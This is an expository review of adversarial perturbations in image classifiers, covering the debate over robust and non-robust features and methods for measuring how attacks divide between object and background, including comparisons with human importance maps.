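# Do adversarial perturbations match what people see? Visual concepts, and how attacks divide between object and background

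## Adversarial perturbations and the dispute over what they contain

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a neural network give a wrong output. Most of the research concerns image recognition, where the change can be too faint for a person to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first described the effect. They searched for the change that most increased a network's prediction error, and found that the same change could fool another network trained on different images. The perturbations therefore seemed to be connected to the images, or to what all such networks learn from them, and not just to a quirk of one network. Researchers still disagree about what the connection is and whether a person could recognise anything in the perturbations. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples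 requires solving exponential misalignment*, call the origins of the phenomenon mysterious.

### From a classifier to an attack

An image classifier takes an image x, represented as a list of numbers (3,072 for 32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and returns a probability for each class. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a network with parameters θ does on image x when the correct label is y. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss on labelled images. An attacker leaves θ unchanged and computes the input gradient, ∇ₓL, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each number in the image were increased slightly.

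The attacker then looks for a perturbation δ that makes the network misclassify x + δ, while keeping the size of δ, as measured by a norm, within a budget ε. The max norm, L∞, is the largest change to any single value, and a common budget for small images is 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an L2 budget allows larger changes to a few pixels or small changes across the whole picture. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while in a targeted attack the attacker picks the wrong class in advance and lowers the loss for that label.

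The simplest method is the fast gradient sign method, introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). It takes one step, δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL), which moves each pixel value up or down by ε wherever the gradient is nonzero. The perturbation is therefore about as strong on the background as on the object, regardless of which parts of the image the network relies on.

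Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps of the same kind, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the standard attack. It runs as follows:

1. Start at the image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss (for a targeted attack, the direction that lowers the loss for the target class).
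4. If the result lies outside the budget, project it back to the nearest allowed point. Under the max norm this means clipping any value that has strayed more than ε from the original.
5. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, an untargeted attack under the max norm is

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x(t), y)) )

For instance, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) used ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. For an L2 budget, the attacker normally scales the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking its sign, so some pixels can change more than others.

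Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images. The final losses were nearly equal, but the perturbations were far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees to each other. An image therefore has many perturbations that work about equally well, and a picture of one perturbation doesn't show the others.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimisation over a maximisation:

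min over θ of the average, over labelled images (x, y), of ( max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the worst allowed perturbation of each image against the current network. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so the trained network resists attacks for which PGD is a good proxy but has no proven resistance to others. Their best network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, classified 46% of test images correctly under the strongest attack they tried. Normal training gives much less protection. One normally trained network that Salvatore and colleagues tested classified 94.78% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly and none under attack.

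### Three accounts of the content

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect to small changes adding up across many input values. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, w·x. A perturbation η changes this sum by w·η, and the most damaging choice within a max-norm budget of ε is η = ε · sign(w). If the image has n values and the average size of a weight is m, the sum shifts by εmn. The shift therefore grows with n even though the budget per pixel stays the same. At equal ε and m, an image of 224 × 224 pixels allows a shift 49 times that of a CIFAR-10 image. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

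On this account, a perturbation may look like noise but is not random, because random changes mostly cancel out in the sum. In *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and Lee (2022) randomly added or subtracted 0.02 at every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average accuracy of four ImageNet classifiers stayed at 81.8%. The account also gives no reason to expect a perturbation to contain a recognizable picture. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, a case where the sign step is exactly the worst perturbation under the max norm. The step raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, but a person looking at the perturbation could not readily see any connection to 3s or 7s.

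Salvatore and colleagues have since given a geometric explanation that also doesn't settle what the perturbations contain. They estimate that the set of images a normally trained network confidently assigns to one CIFAR-10 class has about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, while the set of natural photographs of that class has roughly 20. Almost any image is therefore close to one that the network confidently classifies as a cat, and that nearby image need not look like a cat.

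Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) take a quite different view in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that ordinary attacks alter patterns that do predict the class, though people cannot see them. They define their terms for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as how furry the image is, scaled to average zero over the data.

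- A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, meaning that it tends to agree with the label.
- It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker has picked, for every image, the allowed δ that makes y · f(x + δ) as small as possible.
- It is useful but non-robust if it agrees with the label on unmodified images and fails under attack.

Standard training does not favor robust features over non-robust ones, since both reduce the loss. These definitions use the perturbation budget in place of human vision, so "non-robust" and "invisible to people" mean the same thing only to the extent that the budget matches what people fail to notice. Nakkiran objects that the definition is vacuous, because for every robust feature one can construct a non-robust feature that agrees with it on all the real data. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their formal framework does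 not quite capture the intuitive notion, but say that their experiments support a stronger claim than the definitions express.

*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) argues for the remaining account, in which perturbations contain features people would recognise, such as the outline of the attacked object, but noise and missing pieces hide these features.

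### The relabelled-dataset experiment

An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues did the most to make the theory of invisible predictive patterns influential. They trained a network normally, then ran a small targeted attack on each of its training images and gave every perturbed image the label of its target class. For example, they labelled a dog perturbed towards "frog" as a frog, though to a person it was still plainly a dog. They then trained a new network from scratch on these images alone and tested it on the original test set, which had unmodified images and correct labels.

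They built two versions of the training set. In the first, they drew the target class at random for every image, so the visible content had no systematic relation to the label. In the second, each class had a fixed target. For example, every dog image was labeled a frog. The second version is a harder test because the visible content predicts the label perfectly in training but predicts the wrong one in testing, so a network that learned the shape of a dog would call every dog in the test set a frog.

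| Training data | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet is a version of the ImageNet photograph collection with a few broad classes. The new networks had learned something true about frogs from pictures of dogs, and it could only have come from the perturbations. The result could also explain why perturbations carry over between networks. If different networks pick up the same faint patterns, a change to those patterns will fool them all. Consistent with this, when Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-label data, the original network's perturbations most often fooled the designs that had learned most from that data.

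### What later experiments changed

Some of the signal in the random-label version may come from faint traces of robust features that the attack added to the images. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a linear classifier on the random-label data using only ten provably robust features. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that appears to be the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so the leak is a larger part of the effect than the comparison suggests. When trained on the fixed-label data, the same classifier scored 6.81%, worse than guessing. The full fixed-label result is lower than the random-label one, but it is much better evidence for useful non-robust features because leakage is unlikely to explain it.

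Nakkiran showed that perturbations need not carry any such signal. The method pushes one network towards the target class while keeping ten other networks on the correct label. The resulting perturbations fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary PGD perturbations fooled a new network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-label experiment with these perturbations, the new network got only 2.5% of the original test set right, because it had learned to attach the wrong labels to the visible content. Even with ordinary PGD, the outcome depended on the norm. Under an L2 budget the new network gave the correct label more often than the shifted one, 33.2% to 27.3%, but under the max norm it followed the visible content and gave the shifted label more often, 40.4% to 23.7%.

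In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that some perturbations are only defects of one network, and said they had never claimed otherwise. They claim that standard attacks do alter useful features, so repairing defects will not make the problem go away. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the same division in its analysis, separating attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that do not.

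In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) removed the perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly, had it label the CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these mislabelled, unaltered images reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. Wallace interprets this to mean that the labels leak information about the first network, so the new one partly copies it. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the new network copies features, which was their point, and that copying alone cannot explain why networks learn nothing from Nakkiran's images. Their answer is good, because in the random-label version the perturbation is the only link between image and label, so it must carry information. But Wallace's experiment makes it harder to say how much of that information describes frogs in general and how much describes one network's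 way of spotting them.

A more damaging test is whether the patterns are useful for anything except predicting labels. For *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built image sets containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features and trained networks on them in several ways, including methods that use no labels. They scored each result as a fraction of what the same method achieved with natural images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, non-robust features kept 0.645 of the accuracy under ordinary labelled training. The fraction fell to 0.141 for diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, and to 0.074 for contrastive learning, which learns to match altered copies of the same picture. Robust features kept between 0.775 and 0.880 in all three cases. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific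 to one way of training. Both image sets came from networks trained with labels, so that origin alone cannot explain the gap between robust and non-robust features.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition causes adversarial examples. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. An attacker can change many overlapping features slightly, and the small errors add up in the feature the attacker wants to change. A perturbation would then look like noise because it mixes pieces of many features unrelated to each other or to the target. In small artificial models, they showed that more superposition makes a model more vulnerable and that adversarial training reduces superposition. In a real image network, they could test only the effect of adversarial training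 and had to measure superposition indirectly.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. In an artificial model with 30 strong and 70 weak features, adversarial training discarded exactly the 70 weak ones. But the strong features were designed to be 30 times as large as the weak ones, so the experiment shows that the two accounts are compatible but does not show that the same holds for photographs.

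Later work extends the original finding to other images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the relabelling procedure to medical images and reports that such features are widespread there too. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unperturbed test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than normally trained ones, because non-robust features mislead the normally trained networks.

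### Where it lies, what it depicts, what it explains

These experiments show that ordinary perturbations can carry information a network can use. Since the learners were all networks, what a person would find in the perturbations remains untested here. Menn and colleagues cite the relabelling result to support the opposite view, arguing that the new network learned about the target class because the perturbations contained recognisable characteristics.

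The question "does the perturbation match what people see?" is hard to settle partly because it combines three questions. The first is how much of the perturbation falls on the object and how much on the background. The second is whether its pattern resembles an object, a part or a texture that people can name. The third is whether it explains the network's decision.

Extending an example of Nakkiran's shows how a perturbation can lie on an object without depicting it. Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify a photograph of a dog as a plane. Planes usually appear against blue sky, so the gradient may well make the picture bluer. If the attacker changes only pixels inside the dog's outline, the whole perturbation lies on the dog, and the match is perfect by any measure of location. But the perturbation is a faint blue tint that depicts no ear, muzzle or fur, and it resembles sky, if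 anything.

The tint explains something about the network, though less than its position suggests. If it changes the answer, then blue in those pixels raises the network's score for "plane" relative to "dog". The network may have learned that association from its training photographs. But the tint doesn't show why the network classified the unmodified picture as "dog", which could have been because of the ears, the grass behind the animal or a pattern nobody can see. Ilyas and colleagues take that last possibility further and conclude that, as long as networks rely on non-robust features, an explanation of their decisions cannot be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people.

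## Measuring how a perturbation divides between object and background

Location is the easiest part of the match to measure. Given a perturbation and an outline of the object, we can add up the changes inside the outline and compare them with the changes outside. But the result depends heavily on the attack and on how we add up the changes. For some common attacks, the result is almost the same for any network, regardless of which parts of the image it relies on.

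### Masks and measures

A measurement goes through five steps:

1. Choose the images, preferably with objects of different sizes in different places.
2. Get a mask for each image, which marks the object's pixels as foreground and leaves the rest as background.
3. Choose the network and the attack, including the norm, the budget and the number of attack steps.
4. Summarise the strength of the perturbation over the foreground and over the background.
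5. Compare the result with what a perturbation with no preference would give on the same masks.

The mask determines which part of an image counts as the object, and researchers obtain masks in different ways. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) lists existing segmentation labels, general-purpose segmentation models and models that predict the foreground as sources. For ImageNet photographs, *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) takes its masks from ImageNet-S. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (Luo, Boix and colleagues, 2015) uses the rectangular boxes that human annotators drew around ImageNet objects. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) defines the foreground as whatever draws a viewer's gaze. Under that definition, the mask can be scattered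 spots if a model predicts eye fixations, or a connected area if a model segments the most noticeable object. Human importance maps are narrower, since they mark only the parts people found useful for recognising the object.

Write δᵢ for the change to value i of the image, F for the values inside the mask and B for those outside. The two main measures are

foreground share = (sum of δᵢ² over F) / (sum of δᵢ² over the whole image)

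density ratio = (average of |δᵢ| over F) / (average of |δᵢ| over B)

The foreground share is the fraction of the attack energy, measured as the sum of squares, that lies on the object. For an evenly spread perturbation, it equals the fraction of the image that the object covers. A share of 60% therefore means that the energy is strongly concentrated on the object if the object covers 20% of the image, but slightly concentrated on the background if the object covers 65%. The density ratio accounts for the object's area, so an evenly spread perturbation has a ratio of 1 whatever the object's size.

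Suppose a grey image has 100 pixels, 40 of them on the object, and a perturbation has strength 2 on the object and 1 elsewhere. The density ratio is 2. The absolute changes add up to 80 on the object and 60 off it, so the object has 57% of the absolute change. The squared changes add up to 160 and 60, so the foreground share is 73%. These are three measures of the same perturbation, so a reader who compares 57% from one paper with 73% from another may see a difference that isn't there.

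Squaring gives extra weight to a few large changes, so the density ratio and the foreground share can give opposite results about which region is perturbed more. Suppose the background in the example still has an average strength of 1, but the whole perturbation there is concentrated in six pixels of strength 10. The density ratio is still 2, but the background now has 600 units of energy against the object's 160. The foreground share therefore drops to 21%, about half of what an even spread would give.

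*Structured Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) instead divides the L2 norm of the perturbation inside a region by its L2 norm over the whole image, which gives the square root of an energy share. The region was the part of the picture that counted most towards the correct class, according to a heat map computed from the network's activations, rather than the object itself. Over 500 ImageNet examples, the average score was 0.65 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works, and 0.77 for the paper's own attack, which limits the changes to a few blocks of the picture. Squaring these averages gives roughly 42% and 59% of the energy. A follow-up, *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019), set the region to the top 30% of the heat map, so an even spread would score √0.3, or 0.55.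 If the 2018 scores used the same cut-off, 0.65 shows only a moderate preference for the region.

The 2018 experiments also give a reason not to rely on energy alone. On ImageNet, the Carlini–Wagner attack changed an average of about 263,000 values per image, most of the picture, while the block attack changed about 52,000. When Xu and colleagues kept just the largest changes in each Carlini–Wagner perturbation, as many as the block attack used, only 6.7% of the perturbations still fooled the network. The faint changes were therefore usually necessary, even though they barely affect an energy share.

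### The F2B results

Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, measured a density ratio with soft masks. They call it F2B, for foreground to background:

F2B(δ) = [ Σ |δᵢ| pᵢ / Σ pᵢ ] / [ Σ |δᵢ| (1 − pᵢ) / Σ (1 − pᵢ) ]

Here pᵢ is the probability, estimated by a segmentation network, that pixel i belongs to the main object. Azizmalayeri and Rohban describe F2B as the total perturbation in the foreground divided by the total in the background, but the formula also divides each total by the size of its region, so it compares averages. If every pᵢ is 0 or 1, F2B equals the density ratio. Intermediate values move F2B towards 1, because each pixel then counts partly in both regions. In the 100-pixel example, if the network gave 0.9 on the object and 0.1 elsewhere, F2B would be 1.74, while the true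 density ratio is 2.

The measurement was meant to compare two attacks for use in adversarial training. Both attacks raise the loss, with a penalty on the size of the perturbation. One measures size by the L2 norm, which treats all pixels alike. The other uses LPIPS, a perceptual distance that measures how much the activations in a pretrained network's internal layers change. Azizmalayeri and Rohban argue that those layers respond mainly to the object, so LPIPS penalizes changes to the object more heavily and pushes the perturbation into the background.

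| Images | Average F2B, L2 penalty | Average F2B, perceptual penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 1.42 |
| ImageNet-100 (100 of the ImageNet classes) | 1.16 | 1.06 |

The differences are in the predicted direction. All four averages are also above 1, so the object changed more per pixel than the background even under the perceptual penalty. On ImageNet-100, though, the preference for the object is slight. With the 40-pixel object from the example, a ratio of 1.16 puts 46.4 units of absolute change on the object for every 60 off it, or about 44% of the total, compared with 40% if the change were spread evenly. The CIFAR-10 ratio of 1.69 corresponds to 53%.

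Azizmalayeri and Rohban do not say which networks they attacked to get these averages. For the rest of the paper, they trained all their classifiers adversarially, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 for ImageNet-100. The averages therefore probably describe adversarially trained networks and may not be typical of normally trained ones. It is also unclear why CIFAR-10 scored so much higher, because the two datasets differed in their photographs, image resolution and segmentation method, and probably in the networks attacked.

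### How the norm fixes part of the answer

The penalty moved the ratio in these experiments, and the norm of the budget can matter far more. A linear classifier, whose score w·x changes by w·δ, shows why. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the score as far as possible. (To lower it, reverse every sign.)

Under an L2 budget of ε, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that w·δ is at most ‖w‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂, and that it reaches this limit only when δ points in the same direction as w. The worst perturbation is therefore

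δ = ε · w / ‖w‖₂

When one squares this and takes the share, ε and ‖w‖₂ cancel:

foreground share = (sum of wᵢ² over F) / (sum of wᵢ² over the whole image)

So the foreground share equals the share of the squared weights that lie on the object. It is a property of the classifier, so one that gave more weight to the background would have a lower share.

Under the max norm, the worst perturbation is ε · sign(w), as in the argument by Goodfellow and colleagues. It changes a value with a weight of 0.001 as much as a value with a weight of 100. If no weight is exactly zero, every value contributes ε² to the energy, so the foreground share equals the object's share of the area and the density ratio is 1, regardless of the size of the weights. A classifier that relied almost entirely on the grass behind the dog would get the same numbers as one that relied on the dog.

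An L1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes. *Revisiting PGD Attacks for Stability Analysis of Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems* (2022) gives the solution for a linear function, which is to put the whole budget on the single entry with the largest gradient. The foreground share is then either 0 or 100%.

Suppose the 40 object pixels in the example have weight 2 and the other 60 have weight 1. The three budgets give:

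| Budget | Worst perturbation | Foreground share | Object's part of the change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | proportional to the weights | 73% | 73% |
| Max norm | equal strength everywhere | 40% | 57% |
| L1 | one object pixel | 100% | 100% |

The last column adds up wᵢδᵢ, the amount by which each change moves the score. Under the max norm, the perturbation is equally strong on the object and the background, yet more than half of its effect comes through the object. Something similar can happen in a deep network. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) tracks the prediction at each location in an image during a 20-step targeted PGD attack towards the class "sombrero". The attack flipped the prediction at particular locations instead of shifting all locations by the same amount. A map of a perturbation's strength may not show which regions produce its effect, so measuring that requires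 perturbing one region alone.

Deep networks are not linear, but each step of PGD solves the linear problem above with the current gradient in place of w. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) reports that when PGD under the max norm was run to convergence on CIFAR-10, most values ended at plus or minus the full budget, with similar results on ImageNet. So even after many steps, the size of the perturbation gives little information about location. Xu and colleagues (2019) compared four attacks, using 5,000 ImageNet examples for each, and found that the iterated sign attack had the lowest share of its strength in the regions that mattered to the network. They also attribute this to the sign operation, which perturbs every pixel. The ranking held for three ways of drawing the heat map.

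The max-norm budget does not require the sign step, though. Azizmalayeri and Rohban ran 40 steps of PGD under the max norm, once with signs and once with the gradient itself, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The version without signs was the stronger attack in all eight comparisons. The largest difference was for a CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy fell to 17.95% with signs and to 10.62% without. They did not measure where the two kinds of perturbation fell. Still, an attack that keeps the size of the gradient can change unimportant pixels by less than the budget allows, so someone who has to use the max norm could learn more about location by omitting the sign step, at least before the attack converges.

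### Maps of where attacks fall

Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, mapped the average location of perturbations over many images. They did this for the fast gradient sign method at two budgets, its iterated version and four other attacks, including Carlini–Wagner and the original L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues. They showed these maps beside a map of the average location of the most noticeable object, and concluded that most attacks search the whole image without regard for where the object is. They expect this especially of attacks that minimise a high-order norm such as the max norm, which hardly limits how many pixels can change.

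The linear case predicts this for the sign methods. For the other attacks, an average map is weak evidence because averaging discards the match between each perturbation and its own image. Suppose the object is on the left in half of the images and on the right in the other half. A perturbation that always lands on the object and one that always lands on the opposite side both produce an average map with two bright areas. Only a share or ratio computed for each image can distinguish these cases.

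Luo and colleagues had come to a different view of L-BFGS by looking at single images. They wrote that its perturbation was concentrated on the object, while the sign perturbation was spread through the whole picture. Judging by eye from a few hundred examples, they estimated that the sign perturbation becomes visible at a change of about 15 brightness steps, whether measured as the average or the largest change. They estimated that the L-BFGS perturbation becomes visible at an average change of 15 but a maximum of 100, which fits a perturbation with high peaks in a few places. *FineFool* (2018) likewise reports that gradient-based perturbations gather near the object, especially along its contour, but illustrates this with magnified examples. The observations by Luo and colleagues are compatible with the maps for the sign methods but conflict with them for L-BFGS, and comparing example pictures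 with averaged maps is not enough to settle the conflict.

*A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) describes the sign-based noise of max-norm attacks as a fine, nearly random pattern spread uniformly over the image, whereas the sharp changes in a clean photograph are concentrated on edges. The detector adds up how sharply neighbouring pixels differ and divides by the image's total squared brightness. On a photograph of peppers, with a budget of 16/255, the fast gradient sign method raised this number to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its clean value, and PGD raised it to about twice the clean value. A smooth wave pattern with the same maximum strength left it within 1% of the clean value.

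The wave pattern also covers the whole image, so the detector responds to how fine-grained a perturbation is, not to how evenly it is spread. Corbino used no object mask, so the evidence for uniformity is the design of the sign step and a picture of the result for this one photograph. That evidence is good for the one-step attack, except at pixels too close to black or white to take the full change. It is weaker for PGD, which by Corbino's account left part of the perturbation below the budget.

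### How measurements go wrong

An attack can seem to favour the object only because the object is centred. Luo and colleagues point out that in CIFAR and in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the object is always in the middle and at the same scale. Any attack that favours the middle of the frame will then have a ratio above 1. Some networks may well make attacks favour the middle, since in a typical 3 × 3 convolution an interior pixel feeds nine outputs and a corner pixel only four. Shuffling the masks, so that each perturbation is scored against the outline from another image, tests for this effect. If the ratio hardly falls, the perturbation depends on position in the frame rather than on the object. Azizmalayeri and Rohban report no such test for their ratio of 1.69 on CIFAR-10.

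Poor masks distort the two measures in different ways. *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (2019) used a small network to draw boxes around objects and notes that the boxes were imperfect, so a few of the pixels outside them belonged to the object. In the example, a mask that misses ten of the 40 object pixels lowers both measures, to a ratio of 1.75 and a share of 55%. If a box is too large and includes 20 background pixels along with the whole object, the density ratio falls from 2 to 1.67 while the foreground share rises from 73% to 82%. The share rises only because the region has grown, and an even spread would now give a share of 60%.

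Errors at the outline matter most if the perturbation is strongest there. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) argues that in networks that label every pixel, the pixels near object boundaries, in complex textures or on small objects are the easiest to perturb, while large uniform backgrounds are fairly stable. (Its own attack gives extra weight to foreground pixels, so a high density ratio for that attack would partly reflect the weighting.) The effect of a misplaced outline depends on resolution. The outermost ring of pixels is 23% of a square object 16 pixels wide, as in a CIFAR-10 image, but only 3.5% of one 112 pixels wide. *Query-Only Prompt-Agnostic Attacks on Visual In-Context Learning* (2026) deals with a similar problem by expanding the foreground mask to include the boundary, and by shrinking it where it needs pixels free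 of background colour. Measurements can use the same method to report the shrunken interior, the band around the outline and the remaining background separately, which would show whether the perturbation favours the object or only its edge.

Clipping can make an attack appear to favour the object or the background when it does not. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so an attack with budget ε can raise a value x by at most min(ε, 1 − x) and lower it by at most min(ε, x). Suppose a mid-toned object stands against a pure white background, and a sign attack pushes half of the background values up and half down. The white pixels cannot go any higher, so the average size of the change is ε/2 in the background and ε on the object. The density ratio is therefore 2, even though the attack treated every pixel alike. The right baseline for such an image is a random-sign perturbation clipped in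 the same way.

The number and size of the attack steps also affect the density ratio. Corbino's PGD took 20 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 16/255. A pixel value whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the budget after eight steps, while one whose gradient changes sign at random typically ends up only about 9/255 from where it started. If gradients keep their sign more consistently on the object than off it, the ratio will be above 1, but it will change with the number of steps. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) found that some standard step sizes left the perturbation well below its nominal budget. Random starts also distort the ratio. The attack that Azizmalayeri and Rohban propose takes only five steps from random noise, and whatever remains of that noise is spread evenly and pulls the ratio towards 1. A sensible precaution is to repeat the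 measurement with more steps and check whether the ratio settles.

An average of the ratios can be misleading even when every ratio is correct. If one image has a density ratio of 2 and another has 0.5, the preferences are equal and opposite, but the average is 1.25, which suggests a preference for the object. Averaging the inverse ratios, background over foreground, also gives 1.25, so the same images would then seem to show a preference for the background. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 1, meaning no overall preference. The choice of average matters most when effects are small. On ImageNet-100 under the perceptual penalty, the average F2B is 1.06, which could arise if half of the images had a ratio of 1.41 and the other half had its inverse, 0.71. Azizmalayeri and Rohban report only the averages, not the spread between images, so the 1.06 may not reflect any overall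 preference for the object.

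## Comparing perturbations with what people use to recognise objects

An object mask treats every pixel of a dog alike, but people rely on some parts more than others to recognise it. A perturbation on the muzzle can have the same density ratio as one on the flank, although a person would find the dog much harder to recognise without its muzzle. Researchers at Brown University have therefore replaced the mask with a human importance map, which grades pixels by how much they help people recognise the object.

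### The ClickMe maps

Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning what and where to attend*, collected such maps through an online game called ClickMe. A round goes as follows:

1. The player gets an ImageNet photograph with the name of the object written above it.
2. The player uses the mouse to paint over the parts that are most informative for recognising the object. Each position of the cursor marks a patch of 14 × 14 pixels.
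3. A neural network receives a version of the photograph that contains only the painted parts. The game enlarges each patch to 21 × 21 pixels here, so that the network can succeed within seconds.
4. The round ends when the right answer is among the network's top five guesses, or after seven seconds. The player earns more points for a faster success.

In nearly eight months, 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 images. A pixel's importance is the proportion of players who painted it. Most single maps are coarse because there were only about 2.4 per image, but they show clear patterns. Players nearly always painted the faces of animals, even of snakes, and they favoured the fronts of vehicles, with their engines, cockpits and wheels.

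Linsley and colleagues found no sign that players, whose partner was a network, had learned to paint what helps networks instead of what helps people. The 200 most frequent players got a correct answer from the network in 53.64% of the first half of their rounds and 53.61% of the second half. The researchers also tested the maps on 120 new participants, who had about half a second to decide whether a picture contained an animal. One group saw the parts that ClickMe players would have painted, and their accuracy levelled off when 6% of the image's pixels were visible. The other group saw the parts that attract attention when people view a picture without a task, and they needed the full image to do as well.

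Two players' maps of the same image had an average rank correlation of 0.58, after blurring with a window 49 pixels wide. Maps of two unrelated images had a correlation of 0.18. Much of the 0.18 probably comes from players painting near the middle of the image, so centre bias can inflate a perturbation's match with these maps, as it can a density ratio.

### Computing adversarial alignment

Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, compared these maps with perturbations. They define a network's adversarial alignment as the Spearman correlation between the perturbation and the human importance map, averaged over images. To compute it for one image, rank the pixels by perturbation strength, rank them again by human importance, and compare the two rankings. If there are n pixels and no ties, and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of pixel i, then

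ρ = 1 − 6 · (sum of dᵢ²) / ( n(n² − 1) )

The result is 1 if the rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose a photograph of a dog consists of five equal patches:

| Patch | Human importance | Perturbation strength |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 5 | 5 |
| Body | 4 | 3 |
| Grass | 3 | 9 |
| Hill | 2 | 2 |
| Sky | 1 | 1 |

The grass has the strongest perturbation, followed by the face and the body. The rank differences are 1, 1, 2, 0 and 0, so ρ is 0.7. This looks like good agreement with people, but a high alignment score does not mean that most of the perturbation lies on the object. Here the average strength is 4 on both the dog and the background, so the density ratio is exactly 1. The foreground share is only 28%, although the dog covers 40% of the picture. Ranks don't reflect how much stronger one patch is than the next, so the correlation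 would be the same if the perturbation on the grass were 900.

The measure also requires an attack whose strength varies from pixel to pixel, which is one reason Linsley and colleagues used PGD under an L2 budget rather than the fast gradient sign method.

### The survey of 283 networks

Linsley and colleagues tested 283 networks. These included 127 convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, and 123 vision transformers, which split the image into patches and let every patch influence every other. There were also 15 hybrids, and 18 networks with special training apparently make up the rest. The test set was 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class and each with a ClickMe map. For every network and image, they looked for the smallest perturbation that changed the answer:

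1. Choose a lower limit for the budget, at which the attack should fail, and an upper limit, at which it should succeed.
2. Run three steps of L2 PGD with a budget halfway between the limits.
3. If the network still gives the correct answer, raise the lower limit to this budget. Otherwise, reduce the upper limit to it.
4. Repeat until the limits nearly meet, and keep the successful perturbation.

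The average L2 size of these perturbations is the network's perturbation tolerance. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have higher tolerance (rank correlation 0.70) but lower adversarial alignment (−0.53). MixNet-L, a convolutional network with 78.98% accuracy, had an alignment of 0.38. The most accurate network, a giant transformer called EVA, had 89.57% accuracy and an alignment of −0.15. Fooling EVA took a large perturbation, mainly on the background.

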